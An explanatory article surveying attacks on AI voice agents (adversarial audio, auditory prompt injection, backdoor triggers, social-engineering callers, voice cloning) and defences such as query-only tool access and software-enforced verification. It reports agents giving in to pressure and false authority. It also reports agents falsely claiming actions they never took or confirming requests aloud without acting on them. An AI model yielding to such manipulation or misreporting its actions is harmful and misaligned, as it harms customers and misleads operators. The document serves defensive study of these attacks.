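# Adversarial Audio and Social Engineering Against AI Voice Agents, and the Defences

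## How a voice agent hears, decides and acts

A voice agent is a computer system that holds spoken conversations and can act through other software. For example, when a customer calls a bank and asks for their balance, the agent looks it up and says it aloud. Its core is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece based on the preceding text. If the model also takes sound as input, researchers call it an audio-language model. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to perform tasks such as reading an account, resetting a password or sending an email.

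Tool calls are also the reason to attack such a system. Fraudsters have long used social engineering, meaning deception or pressure, to get call-centre staff to break rules, and they can try the same on an agent. Attackers can also use adversarial audio, which has no real counterpart in attacks on human staff. They compute many small changes to a sound so that the model responds as they chose, often without a listener noticing anything odd.

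### Where voice agents work in 2026

Banks have given their agents different amounts of authority. In July, SEB in Lithuania put a voice robot on its phone line for nights, weekends and holidays, according to Lrytas' *Viename bankų* (2026). Callers can block a payment card or their online-banking access without speaking to a human, and on the first night none of them asked for one. The Greek lender Alpha Bank's assistant only takes the request, in Greek or English, and passes the caller to a suitable adviser, according to Cyprus Mail's *Alpha Bank expands AI partnership with ElevenLabs for voice banking* (2026). Of the three, Starling Bank in Britain comes closest to letting its assistant move money. Customers can set up a payment by speaking to its app, but The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026) reports that they still have to authorise it with a tap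 on the screen.

Outside banking, the restaurant service Yelp Host takes calls about reservations and food orders (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The property site Zillow is building an assistant that searches for homes and schedules tours (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). Researchers tend to test agents with wider powers than these. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated a bank call centre, an IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher, with agents that could transfer funds, reset passwords and change delivery addresses. None of the three banks above has announced an agent that moves money based on a phone call alone.

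Several of the commercial models behind such services now take audio directly as input. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 and opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September. GPT-Live-1.1 followed on 19 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026) dates Google's newest voice model, Gemini 4 Live, to 2 December. The model starts replying after 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for its predecessor.

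### From a spoken question to a tool call

A caller asks a bank's voice agent, "What is my balance?" The agent is a cascaded system, the older of the two main designs. The microphone turns air pressure into a long series of numbers called the waveform. A speech recogniser turns the waveform into text, and the later stages don't use the sound. The language model receives the text together with the bank's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may call.

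The model should not call any tools until the caller has shown who they are. Li and colleagues built their agents with an authentication phase, in which the agent asks for something like a PIN or the answer to a security question, followed by a service phase. Once the caller has passed, the model writes a tool call, such as the name of a balance function with an account number as its argument. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the balance, the model puts it into a sentence, and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence aloud.

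A persuasive caller has much more opportunity to exploit a voice agent when the model itself checks the PIN. In one version of the Aegis agents, the model could read the raw customer records and compare the caller's answers with them. In the other, it could only send queries through an intermediate layer of software and had no direct access to the records.

In an end-to-end system, the language model receives a representation of the sound itself, so the system does not need a transcript at any stage. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An audio encoder turns the waveform into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of sound. A projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for text, and the language model, here called the decoder, produces the answer. OpenAI argues for merging the stages mainly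 on grounds of speed, because every handoff between separate programs adds delay and can lose the timing of the conversation.

The next step differs even between models from the same company. In OpenAI's Realtime models, the voice model itself selects the function to call, according to the company's migration guide. GPT-Live instead passes the task to a second model, the backend. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-Live creates a "delegation" when it decides that a request needs work. The backend then receives the context of the conversation and issues a function call. The developer's application checks permissions and any confirmation it requires, runs the function and sends back the result, which GPT-Live relays to the caller. A developer can also run the backend independently and build each request from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes.

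GPT-Live therefore sits between the two designs. The model that talks receives sound, while the model that acts can be one that reads only text. This would seem to make it harder to attack with an instruction hidden in the sound, because the instruction would have to change what the first model passes on. But OpenAI offers the split as a way to match speed, cost and depth of reasoning to the task, and it shouldn't be counted as a tested defence.

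The split also means that what an agent says can differ from what it does. According to Diario TI, some developers found that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without ever passing it to the backend. OpenAI also warns in its documentation that interrupting the conversation leaves backend work running, so an application that detects abuse and makes the agent stop talking does not, by doing so, stop a transfer already under way.

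### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript keeps the words and drops nearly everything else: tone, accent, hesitation, a laugh, a second voice in the room, traffic. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the loss an exact form. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a balance enquiry the surplus is close to zero. For recognising sarcasm it can be large, because the same words may be sincere or not.

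An end-to-end model has access to this surplus but does not necessarily use it. Billa compared each of three open models with a cascade that contained the same language model, so that any difference had to come from the handling of sound. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where the sound ought to help, the three open models scored between 30% and 44%, and the strongest cascade scored 52%. Noise also affected end-to-end models more. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 10 percentage points on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, compared with under 3 for the cascade.

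Koduru and colleagues looked for the missing information inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors for recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. The classifier identified the style 82–85% of the time, against 14% by chance. When they asked three of the models to describe the tone in words, accuracy fell to 20–54%. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of whispers, while Qwen2-Audio recognised about 1%. Another model, Chroma, labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing.

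Neither study tested attacks, but the gap they describe is relevant to them. A model may answer as though it had only read the words while its internal activity still carries the rest of the sound, which an attacker could exploit and a detector could perhaps read. I would not apply the percentages to current products, because most of the models were open ones with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* already claimed that a later model responds appropriately to a speaker's emotional expression, though this is a vendor's description rather than a measurement.

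### How sound becomes input to a language model

Language models work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, so "What is my balance?" is about five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token and computes with the vectors. Speech uses more tokens than text. OpenAI charges $32 per million audio input tokens for GPT-Realtime-2, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts the cost of an hour of input at roughly $1.15. That is about ten tokens a second, so the same question, spoken in two seconds, takes about twenty.

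Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, distinguish three ways of bringing sound into the model. The first uses discrete tokens. The system compares the vector for each short stretch of sound with a fixed list of vectors, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. If the codebook holds entry 1 at (1, 0) and entry 2 at (0, 1), a stretch of sound at (0.9, 0.2) becomes token 1, and its small difference from entry 1 is lost. Although this rounding removes detail, a small change in the sound can still do harm by changing the token. A stretch at (0.51, 0.49) becomes token 1, but one at (0.49, 0.51) becomes token 2.

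Continuous features reach the language model without rounding. An adapter (the projector described above) maps each vector into the space of the text vectors. In Qwen2-Audio, it turns each vector of 1,280 numbers into one of 4,096. Koduru and colleagues found that speaking style remained almost as readable after this step as before it. Hybrid designs give the language model both the rounded tokens, which represent meaning compactly, and the continuous features, which preserve acoustic detail.

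Whether a model rounds audio to tokens affects how an attacker works. Attackers usually compute adversarial audio by calculating whether each tiny change in the waveform moves the model's output in the direction they want. Rounding interrupts this calculation, because most tiny changes leave the token unchanged. Chen and colleagues got around this in AudioHijack, their attack through altered recordings, by replacing the rounding with an approximation that lets the calculation go through.

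### Attention weights

Before it produces the next token, a language model has to combine what came earlier. It computes a score $s_i$ for each earlier token $i$ and converts the scores into attention weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each says how much the model draws on one earlier token.

Suppose there are only three earlier tokens. One comes from the bank's rule that the agent must verify callers and has a score of 2. Another is the word "balance" from the caller's question, with a score of 1. The third is a moment of background hum, with a score of 0. The formula gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the rule has the most influence. If an attacker alters the hum so that its score rises to 3, the hum's weight becomes 0.67, the rule's drops to 0.24 and the question's to 0.09. The rule loses nearly two thirds of its weight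 even though the attacker has not changed it.

Chen and colleagues observed that adversarial audio competes with the rest of the input for attention, and designed their attack so that the adversarial audio receives more of it. Attention is therefore a plausible place to look for signs of an attack. Attention weights are harder to interpret than the example suggests, because a real model computes many sets of them in each of dozens of layers, and a high weight does not by itself show what effect the token had.

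### Instructions and data in one stream

Systems that work with typed text can at least label each input as the operator's instructions, the user's request or a document to summarise. Models do not always follow these labels, and if a sentence in the document reads like a command, the model may carry it out. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material that a model processes.

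With sound, the labels are hard to apply. Chen and colleagues point out that in voice chat, a single audio input may contain the user's instruction, the material to be analysed, or both. Suppose a user plays a voicemail to an agent and asks for a summary, and a voice in the voicemail asks for the user's messages to be sent to some address. The user's request and the voicemail reach the same microphone and encoder, and nothing in the waveform marks which words carry the user's authority. A change of voice is a clue, but users sometimes hand the phone to someone else, and a recording can contain an imitation of the user.

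A transcript does not solve this, and can make it worse by merging two voices into one run of text. It does remove most of the sub-linguistic content, the features of the sound below the level of words. But an attacker can still target the speech recogniser, so that false words reach the language model as ordinary text. Researchers were attacking speech recognisers with adversarial audio well before audio-language models existed.

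Google Cloud describes a preview feature, Proactive Audio, that makes the model respond only to speech directed at the device. This could reduce the agent's confusion in a noisy room. But the model judges whether speech is directed at the device from audio that an attacker may control, so the feature is hard to treat as a security boundary.

### Three attackers

The caller chooses the words, the voice, the pace, and what to try after a refusal. Nobody else is listening, so the attack doesn't have to sound natural. Some callers want a jailbreak, which means getting the model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Against a bank's agent, it is often more useful for callers to get an ordinary service they aren't entitled to. The Aegis scenarios include callers who impersonate a customer, extract someone's data or obtain a higher credit limit, and nothing said in such a call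 has to be harmful in itself.

A third-party attacker controls only a recording or some of the background sound. Someone else, usually the user, gives that sound to the agent, and the attacker neither knows nor controls what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues call an attack from this position auditory prompt injection. Their examples include online videos, one participant's audio in a meeting, and agents that fetch media from messages or web pages without being asked. The attacker's changes to the audio have to work whatever the user asks, and they have to go unnoticed because the user may be listening.

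Chen and colleagues make up for these handicaps with the strong assumption that the attacker can use the model's parameters to compute the attack, which makes it a white-box attack. This is realistic for the many models whose developers publish the parameters. For a closed model, the attacker has to hope for transfer, meaning that sound made for one model also works on another. Transfer is more likely if the provider has released a closely related model.

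The supplier can tamper with the model before the operator installs it. "Supplier" here means anyone who trains the model, contributes training data or passes on a modified copy. A supplier can plant altered examples in the training data to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites two studies in which a speaker's emotion or accent worked as the trigger, even with a low share of altered examples. An operator who tests the agent with neutral voices would probably never activate such a backdoor.

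### How researchers count successes and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. To measure it for jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues give a model a set of harmful requests, each modified by the attack. An evaluator scores each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not, and the rate is the average score. Both their experiments and Aegis use a language model as the evaluator, so its errors affect the measured rate.

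Attack success rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. In some of their attacks, Feng and colleagues generated several spoken versions of a request and recorded a success if any of them worked. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working, trying twenty would raise the chance of success to 64%. Two published rates are comparable only if the attackers had a similar number of tries.

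The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. Evaluations should report it alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that refused every request would be safe but useless. A defence's effect on this rate should be measured against the same system without the defence, where the rate is rarely zero. The ten open models tested by Feng and colleagues refused 17% of harmless requests with no added defence.

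Detectors, which flag suspicious sounds or calls, need other metrics. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, 100 of which are attacks, and a detector flags 90 of the attacks and 495 of the 9,900 harmless calls.

| Measure | What it gives | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, also called recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless calls that the detector flags | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
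| Precision | Share of flagged calls that are attacks | 90 of 585, or 15% |

Precision is the figure most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common attacks are in the sample. In a laboratory test on 100 attacks and 100 harmless calls, the same detector flags 90 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless calls, for a precision of 95%. This is higher than its precision on the bank's line only because attacks make up half of the laboratory sample, compared with one in a hundred of the bank's calls.

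## Callers who talk an agent into breaking its rules

A caller who wants a voice agent to break a rule can ask it to, then reword the request if the agent refuses. This requires no access to the model or altered audio, though a cloned voice or a fictional story around the request may help.

### Why an agent gives way

Developers train language models to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. This works well with honest callers, who are usually right when they say that the agent misheard an account number. An agent has to accept such corrections to be useful on the telephone. But a fraudster who insists that he has already passed the security check is making the same kind of correction, and the model may have only his words to judge it by. The model also receives the operator's rules as text, so they influence its response without strictly binding it.

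Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Gaslighting Attacks Against Speech Large Language Models*, measured how readily audio-language models drop a correct answer under pressure. They gave five models recordings with multiple-choice questions, for example about the speaker's emotion. When a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up message disputing the answer in one of five styles, without changing the recording. Averaged over the models and the five datasets, accuracy fell by about 44 percentage points when the message cited an authority such as a professor. It fell by 36 points after polite doubt, 35 after anger, 31 after distraction with irrelevant remarks and 23 after sarcasm.

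On one set of spoken questions, the appeal to authority lowered the score of GPT-4o's audio version from 92% to 43% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 93% to 3%. Random guessing would score well above 3%, so Gemini was evidently following the message rather than just guessing.

These figures overstate what a bank should expect. Some of the messages, including the angry ones, asked outright for a different option, so a model that followed the instruction would be scored as wrong. The pressure also came as text, not speech, and giving up a quiz answer is a smaller step than moving money. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the detailed results show an average drop of about 34 points, while the abstract gives 24.3%. Each test contained only one follow-up message, although Feng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that prolonged deception weakens a model's resistance. Wu and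 colleagues also report that background noise makes the pressure more effective. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni with a dataset on which the appeal to authority had already cut accuracy from 87% to 1% in clean audio, so noise could lower accuracy for that style by at most about one more point.

Newer models differ considerably in how easily they give in. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar test with questions about videos, in which Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 67% to 61% after it was contradicted and Qwen3-VL's fell from 66% to 24%. Attackers still often claim false authority. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacking model with no human guidance settled on imitating institutional sources, such as compliance policies and internal memos.

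A persistent caller gets more tries, and each small concession by the agent becomes part of the conversation that the model continues, so a request that would have looked absurd in the first minute can later look like the next step. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents against scammers who write to them, uses attacks that escalate gradually in this way. One kind starts with a request for $50 for parking and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery.

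### One bank call, turn by turn

Li and colleagues built a bank agent for Aegis with ordinary functions for balances, transfers, frozen accounts and credit limits. A fraudulent call to the agent might go as follows.

1. The caller asks to move money. The agent says that it must verify him first, and asks for a phone number and the answer to a security question, such as a pet's name or a city of birth. Relatives and former partners often know both.
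2. The caller gives an answer that is wrong or nearly right. With direct access to the records, the model judges the answer itself, and the caller can plead a bad line or an emergency. With query-only access, an authentication function either returns a session token, a temporary code that the later functions require, or it does not.
3. The caller fails a second time. The agent's instructions tell it to end the call after two failures, but the model itself has to call the function that hangs up. A caller who keeps it talking may still pick up useful details.
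4. Suppose the caller passes, either because the account is his own or because he has obtained the right answer. He asks for a higher credit limit and gives a reason. The function accepts a justification in free text, and the agent's printed instructions set no ceiling, so the model has little to go on except how good the reason sounds.
5. Later in the call he refers to a bank policy that does not exist. If the model accepts it as fact, the false policy stays in the conversation and can influence every decision that follows.

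Persuasion can work wherever the model's judgement alone decides whether a request leads to a tool call. Many systems in use rely on that judgement for more than the identity check. In the cascaded agents that *MTVA-Bench* (2026) examines, the language model has to work out whether the caller has been verified and has consented, and which action is allowed at that moment. Choosing the correct operation is apparently the easier part of the job, since six of the seven models tested were within 6.4 points of one another on it, while overall scores were spread over 24.4 points.

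### What Aegis measured

Li and colleagues automated the caller by using GPT-4o with a speech synthesiser. They gave the attacker one of five goals and one of five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a helpless elderly person, or someone who claims to work for the company. Each persona made ten attempts at each goal, for a total of 50 conversations per goal and 250 per target model. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, with one remark by the attacker and one reply per turn. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each attack as a success or failure from its transcript.

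The five goals apply to all three of the simulated workplaces, although the published rates are not split by workplace:

- Authentication bypass means getting service without passing the identity check, for example to reset an employee's password.
- Privacy leakage means extracting personal or internal data, such as a home address or the details of a shipment.
- Privilege escalation means obtaining more than the caller is entitled to, such as a higher credit limit or administrator rights.
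- Data poisoning means planting false information that the agent records or later acts on.
- Resource abuse means wasting the agent's time, for example with homework questions.

For every goal except authentication bypass, the attacker first logged in with valid credentials. Those results therefore apply to a dishonest customer or an impostor who has already stolen a customer's credentials.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In each cell, the first number is for agents that could read the raw records and the second is for agents that could only send queries.

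| Target model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 / 0 | 16.8 / 0 | 9.5 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 8.4 | 62.6 / 58.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 0 | 10.6 / 8.4 | 8.4 / 10.8 | 67.4 / 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 / 0 | 21.2 / 0 | 14.4 / 10.2 | 11.2 / 12.4 | 57.8 / 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 / 0 | 13.6 / 0 | 8.4 / 6.0 | 6.2 / 9.2 | 43.4 / 53.4 |
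| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 / 0 | 15.2 / 0 | 6.4 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 7.2 | 36.8 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 18.0 / 0 | 27.8 / 0 | 27.8 / 14.8 | 18.8 / 15.2 | 71.8 / 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4 / 0 | 20.8 / 0 | 24.4 / 12.4 | 17.6 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 44.8 |

Removing direct access to the records reduced authentication bypass and privacy leakage to zero for all seven models. The design explains most of this, because a caller cannot talk a model into revealing a record it has never received, and none of the bank agent's functions returns the email addresses, birth dates or home addresses that the judging model looked for. An impostor who guesses or buys the right security answer can still get in, but the judging model's instructions do not count this as a bypass because the session is valid.

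Privilege escalation became rarer for every model but did not disappear. It fell by about half for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Qwen models. Restricting access to the records doesn't address this attack directly, because the caller has already logged in and is asking for something the agent can grant.

When the seven models lost direct access, data poisoning rose for all five closed models but not for the other two. Li and colleagues describe the two sets of rates as similar and do not discuss the rise. A model that cannot see the record may be less able to spot a false claim, but the experiment was not designed to test that, and most of the increases are four points or less.

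Resource abuse has by far the highest success rates and is the least alarming of the five. The judge counted an attack as successful if the agent told a joke or answered a general-knowledge question. This uses the operator's computing time, and the bank agent's printed instructions don't forbid it.

### Personas, voices and human callers

The attacker's persona changed average success rates by only a few percentage points. Attackers who acted impatient or claimed to work for the company did slightly better at privilege escalation, and friendly ones did slightly better at privacy leakage. When Li and colleagues let the attacker switch personas during the call, authentication bypass rates ranged from 8.4% to 19.2% across the models, compared with 9.2% to 18.0% without switching. Replacing GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 as the attacker gave a range of 8.4% to 20.8%.

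This seems to conflict with the large differences Wu and colleagues found between styles of pressure. But the attacker in Aegis adapted to each reply, so an "impatient customer" could also cite a supervisor or turn friendly. Li and colleagues instead credit the agents' strict operating policies. That explanation is hard to accept for the bank agent, whose printed instructions contain few limits.

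They also found that the female synthetic voice did better than the male one in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and goal, but never by more than two percentage points. The pattern is consistent enough to be worth checking in other agents, though a difference this small would hardly affect a fraudster's chances.

Human callers were better than the automated attacker at getting past the identity check. Three people, each with a set goal and the same ten-turn limit, called agents that could read the records. Their bypass rates ranged from 13.6% to 22.0%, three to five percentage points above the automated attacker's on each of the seven models. On the other four goals, they did better than the automated attacker against some models and worse against others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that three callers are too few to represent fraudsters in general. Judging by the paper, none of the three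 was a professional, so an experienced fraudster might well do better.

### Weaknesses of the Aegis figures

Fifty conversations per model leave a wide margin of error. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 50 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{50}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.058, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Zero for all seven models is stronger evidence, because it amounts to no success in 350 attempts, and the design of the query-only agents is a separate reason to believe it. The other rates are less certain, since a measured 10% in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%, a range that includes every authentication bypass rate in the table.

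It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. With 50 attempts, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but 34 of the 35 rates for direct access are not. GPT-4o's 10.4%, for instance, would be 5.2 successful calls. Thirty-four of the 35 rates would fit a denominator of 500, the number of turns in 50 full-length calls. Li and colleagues may have counted turns or averaged several runs, but they describe neither. If they counted turns, the share of calls in which the attacker succeeded at least once could be considerably higher than the reported rates. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, as the text gives 20.8% as the highest rate of authentication bypass where the table has 18.0%, and one passage lists a different set of personas.

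The agents' instructions made them easy targets. The bank agent's prompt told it to follow policies strictly, but also to "NEVER refuse to help or redirect customers to other channels", presumably to stop it from sending people with routine questions to a branch. A model that takes this instruction literally can hardly turn an attacker away. According to its description, the credit-limit function may also approve requests automatically in a special test mode, so some of the privilege escalation may be due more to a permissive function than to a persuadable model.

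The attacker's instructions also invite it to write tool calls itself, which no telephone caller can do. Li and colleagues do not explain what happened to those tool calls.

Finally, the judge had access only to what the agent said, not to what it did. It could count an attack as successful if the agent announced a higher credit limit without calling the function to change it. It could also miss a case where the agent changed the limit without saying so.

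Given these objections, the benefit of query-only access is better supported than any single percentage, because it appears in all seven models and has a clear cause. The absolute rates are a poor guide to what a particular bank should expect.

### Newer agents on the telephone

All seven target models date from 2024 or 2025. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer voice agents, including ones built on GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, as card-services representatives at a fictional bank. The researchers work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform they used. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the simulated caller put adversarial pressure on the agent, for instance to skip the identity check or issue a new card without freezing the old one. The judging model read the tool calls and their results as well as the conversation, which avoids the main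 weakness of judging by transcript alone.

The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who failed the check, but much worse at hiding which detail was wrong, even though their instructions forbade them to reveal anything until every answer matched.

An agent that tells a caller which detail is wrong helps an impostor. Suppose he has ten possible names and ten possible addresses for the owner of a card. The feedback lets him find the name first and then the address, which takes at most 20 attempts instead of up to 100. A cap on failed attempts limits this only if it counts attempts across calls.

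In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) put the identity check for their second benchmark into the software. The agent answers the billing line of an electricity company. Its account tools don't work until a verification function has accepted the caller. That function locks after three failures and doesn't reveal which detail was wrong. The account tools then always use the verified account, so a caller cannot log in as himself and then have the model open someone else's.

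Across fourteen voice systems, including GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live, agents respected this barrier on 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict. This is weak evidence that they resist fraud, because the simulated callers were customers with legitimate requests. Agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers to a human, compared with 4.1% of calm ones, although no task required a transfer.

The same calls show that an agent's words are an unreliable guide to its actions. The simulated callers could hear the agent but not see what it did. On 2,072 calls they believed they had got what they wanted, but on 54.2% of those calls the agent had failed at least one requirement, such as recording the right payment.

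### Longer deceptions, in writing

The best evidence on sustained deception of current models comes from text. A study by He and colleagues tested personal assistants that can pay bills, send messages and open a password manager for their user. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, could only write to the agent from outside, typically posing as a relative, a colleague or an official, and could not alter the agent's instructions or the output of its tools. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, have four levels of difficulty. At the easier levels, the agent can check the story by calling the relative being impersonated, who truthfully denies it. At the hardest level, accomplices have taken over the channels the agent would use to check, and they confirm the story.

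An attack counted as successful if the logs recorded an unauthorised payment or a leak of credentials. On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6, 18.1% against GPT-5.4, 35.0% against Opus 4.6 and 84.3% against the small open model Qwen3-8B. In English, where GPT-6 was not tested, the rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The attacker was a model from the same family as GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, which may have influenced their ranking on the Chinese tasks.

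These rates are far higher than most in Aegis, though the two tests measure different things. The scammers in SEA had more time and often knew a lot about the victim. The agents could also pay out on their own judgement, with no separate software to check who was asking.

The agents verified only 6.7% to 31.6% of the claims they could have checked. Some falsely claimed to have taken action, such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across the Chinese tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. He et al. conclude that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety came from these false claims rather than from real defence.

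Adding a safety warning to the agent's instructions reduced failures, but the effect depended on the model and the attack. GPT-5.4 gave in on one of the 160 Chinese tasks with the warning, compared with 29 without it. GLM-5's failure rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the number of times it falsely claimed to have taken an action rose from 187 to 221. When the attacker's messages also contained direct commands to the model, GPT-5.4 failed on 45.0% of the tasks even with the warning. Adding these commands lowered Opus 4.6's failure rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because they made the deception easier to detect. A model's resistance to persuasion therefore does not predict how it will handle injected instructions.

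Training against simulated scammers also helped. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for checking claims and penalties for dangerous actions, while an attacking model kept devising new tasks. The scammers' success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%.

On average, the untrained models took 36 to 40 turns to first identify the attack and hold to a refusal, with attacks they never identified counted as the maximum number of turns. A second model that only listens, and has no tendency to please the caller, might detect the attack sooner.

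In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) used six audio-language models to score the safety of 24,000 spoken dialogues. They created these from 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns by replacing a single turn with an unsafe one, varying its position, its severity and the type of harm, which included threats, harassment and deception. Feng and colleagues describe the study as one in which malicious instructions, inserted mid-conversation, get past an agent's filters, but Ivry and Watanabe did not attack an agent.

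In a sample, individual human raters recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged 15% of the safe ones. The audio contained some evidence that the transcript lacked, but giving the models both did not always help, and sometimes the two interfered with each other. Detecting fraud on a bank's phone line is likely to be harder, because the unsafe turns in this test were harmful in themselves, while a fraudster's polite request for a higher credit limit is not.

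## Cloned voices and automated callers

A caller who sounds like the customer has less persuading to do. Banks and telephone companies sometimes treat the voice as evidence of identity, a practice called speaker verification. Voice-cloning software weakens this evidence, and a language model connected to the software can also make the calls.

### A voice as evidence of identity

The customer first enrols by recording some speech. A neural network turns the recording into a vector that depends on who is speaking more than on the words. On a later call, the network does the same with the caller's speech, and the system compares the two vectors $a$ and $b$, usually by their cosine similarity:

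$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

If a customer's enrolled vector is (0.6, 0.8) and their speech on a later call gives (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96. A stranger whose speech gives (0.96, −0.28) scores 0.35. Real vectors contain far more numbers, and the gap between the two scores is narrower. Two recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

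The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, with invented figures for 10,000 calls from customers and 10,000 from strangers who claim to be customers.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 (5%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| 0.4 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (0.01%) | 600 (6%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 stops 99 more strangers but turns away 500 more customers. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. Here that rate is 1%. A bank would rarely choose the equal-error threshold, because letting in a thief usually costs it more than asking a customer for further proof.

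In a cascaded agent, the language model receives only a transcript, so separate software has to compare the voices. If that software also makes and enforces the decision, the caller cannot talk the model into accepting a failed check, just as with the query-only agents in Aegis.

### What a clone needs

*De-AntiFake* (2025) describes two ways attackers can clone a voice. Text-to-speech software reads out any text in the target's voice. Voice conversion makes someone else's speech sound like the target while keeping the words, so it suits a fraudster who wants to do the talking. Some newer tools can imitate speakers who were not in their training data, and attackers can use them through commercial services without specialist knowledge.

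The amount of speech an attacker needs to clone a voice depends on the service. According to Hong and colleagues, the commercial service ElevenLabs needs 2 to 30 minutes of the target's speech and costs about $0.73 per speaker, while Aliyun, another commercial service, needs 20 to 30 minutes and costs about $645. Recordings this long are easy to find for anyone who appears in podcasts or gives public talks, but probably harder to find for most bank customers.

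A low false acceptance rate for strangers gives little assurance that a speaker verification system will reject cloned voices. Engineers set the system's acceptance threshold using strangers' scores, and strangers resemble the customer only by chance. Cloning software is built to reproduce the features that make a voice recognisable, which are largely the ones the verification network measures.

To measure the difference, Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three openly available tools and ran the clones through ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network. They set the network's threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors.

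| Cloning tool | Speech it needs | Training time | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS (text-to-speech) | 0.5–2 min | about 10 min | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 (text-to-speech) | 1–5 min | about 2 h | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 10–30 min | about 2 h | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful tool's clones passed the check about 4,000 times as often as ordinary impostors. A threshold high enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also reject many customers, because these clones score, on average, within the normal range for the customer's own voice.

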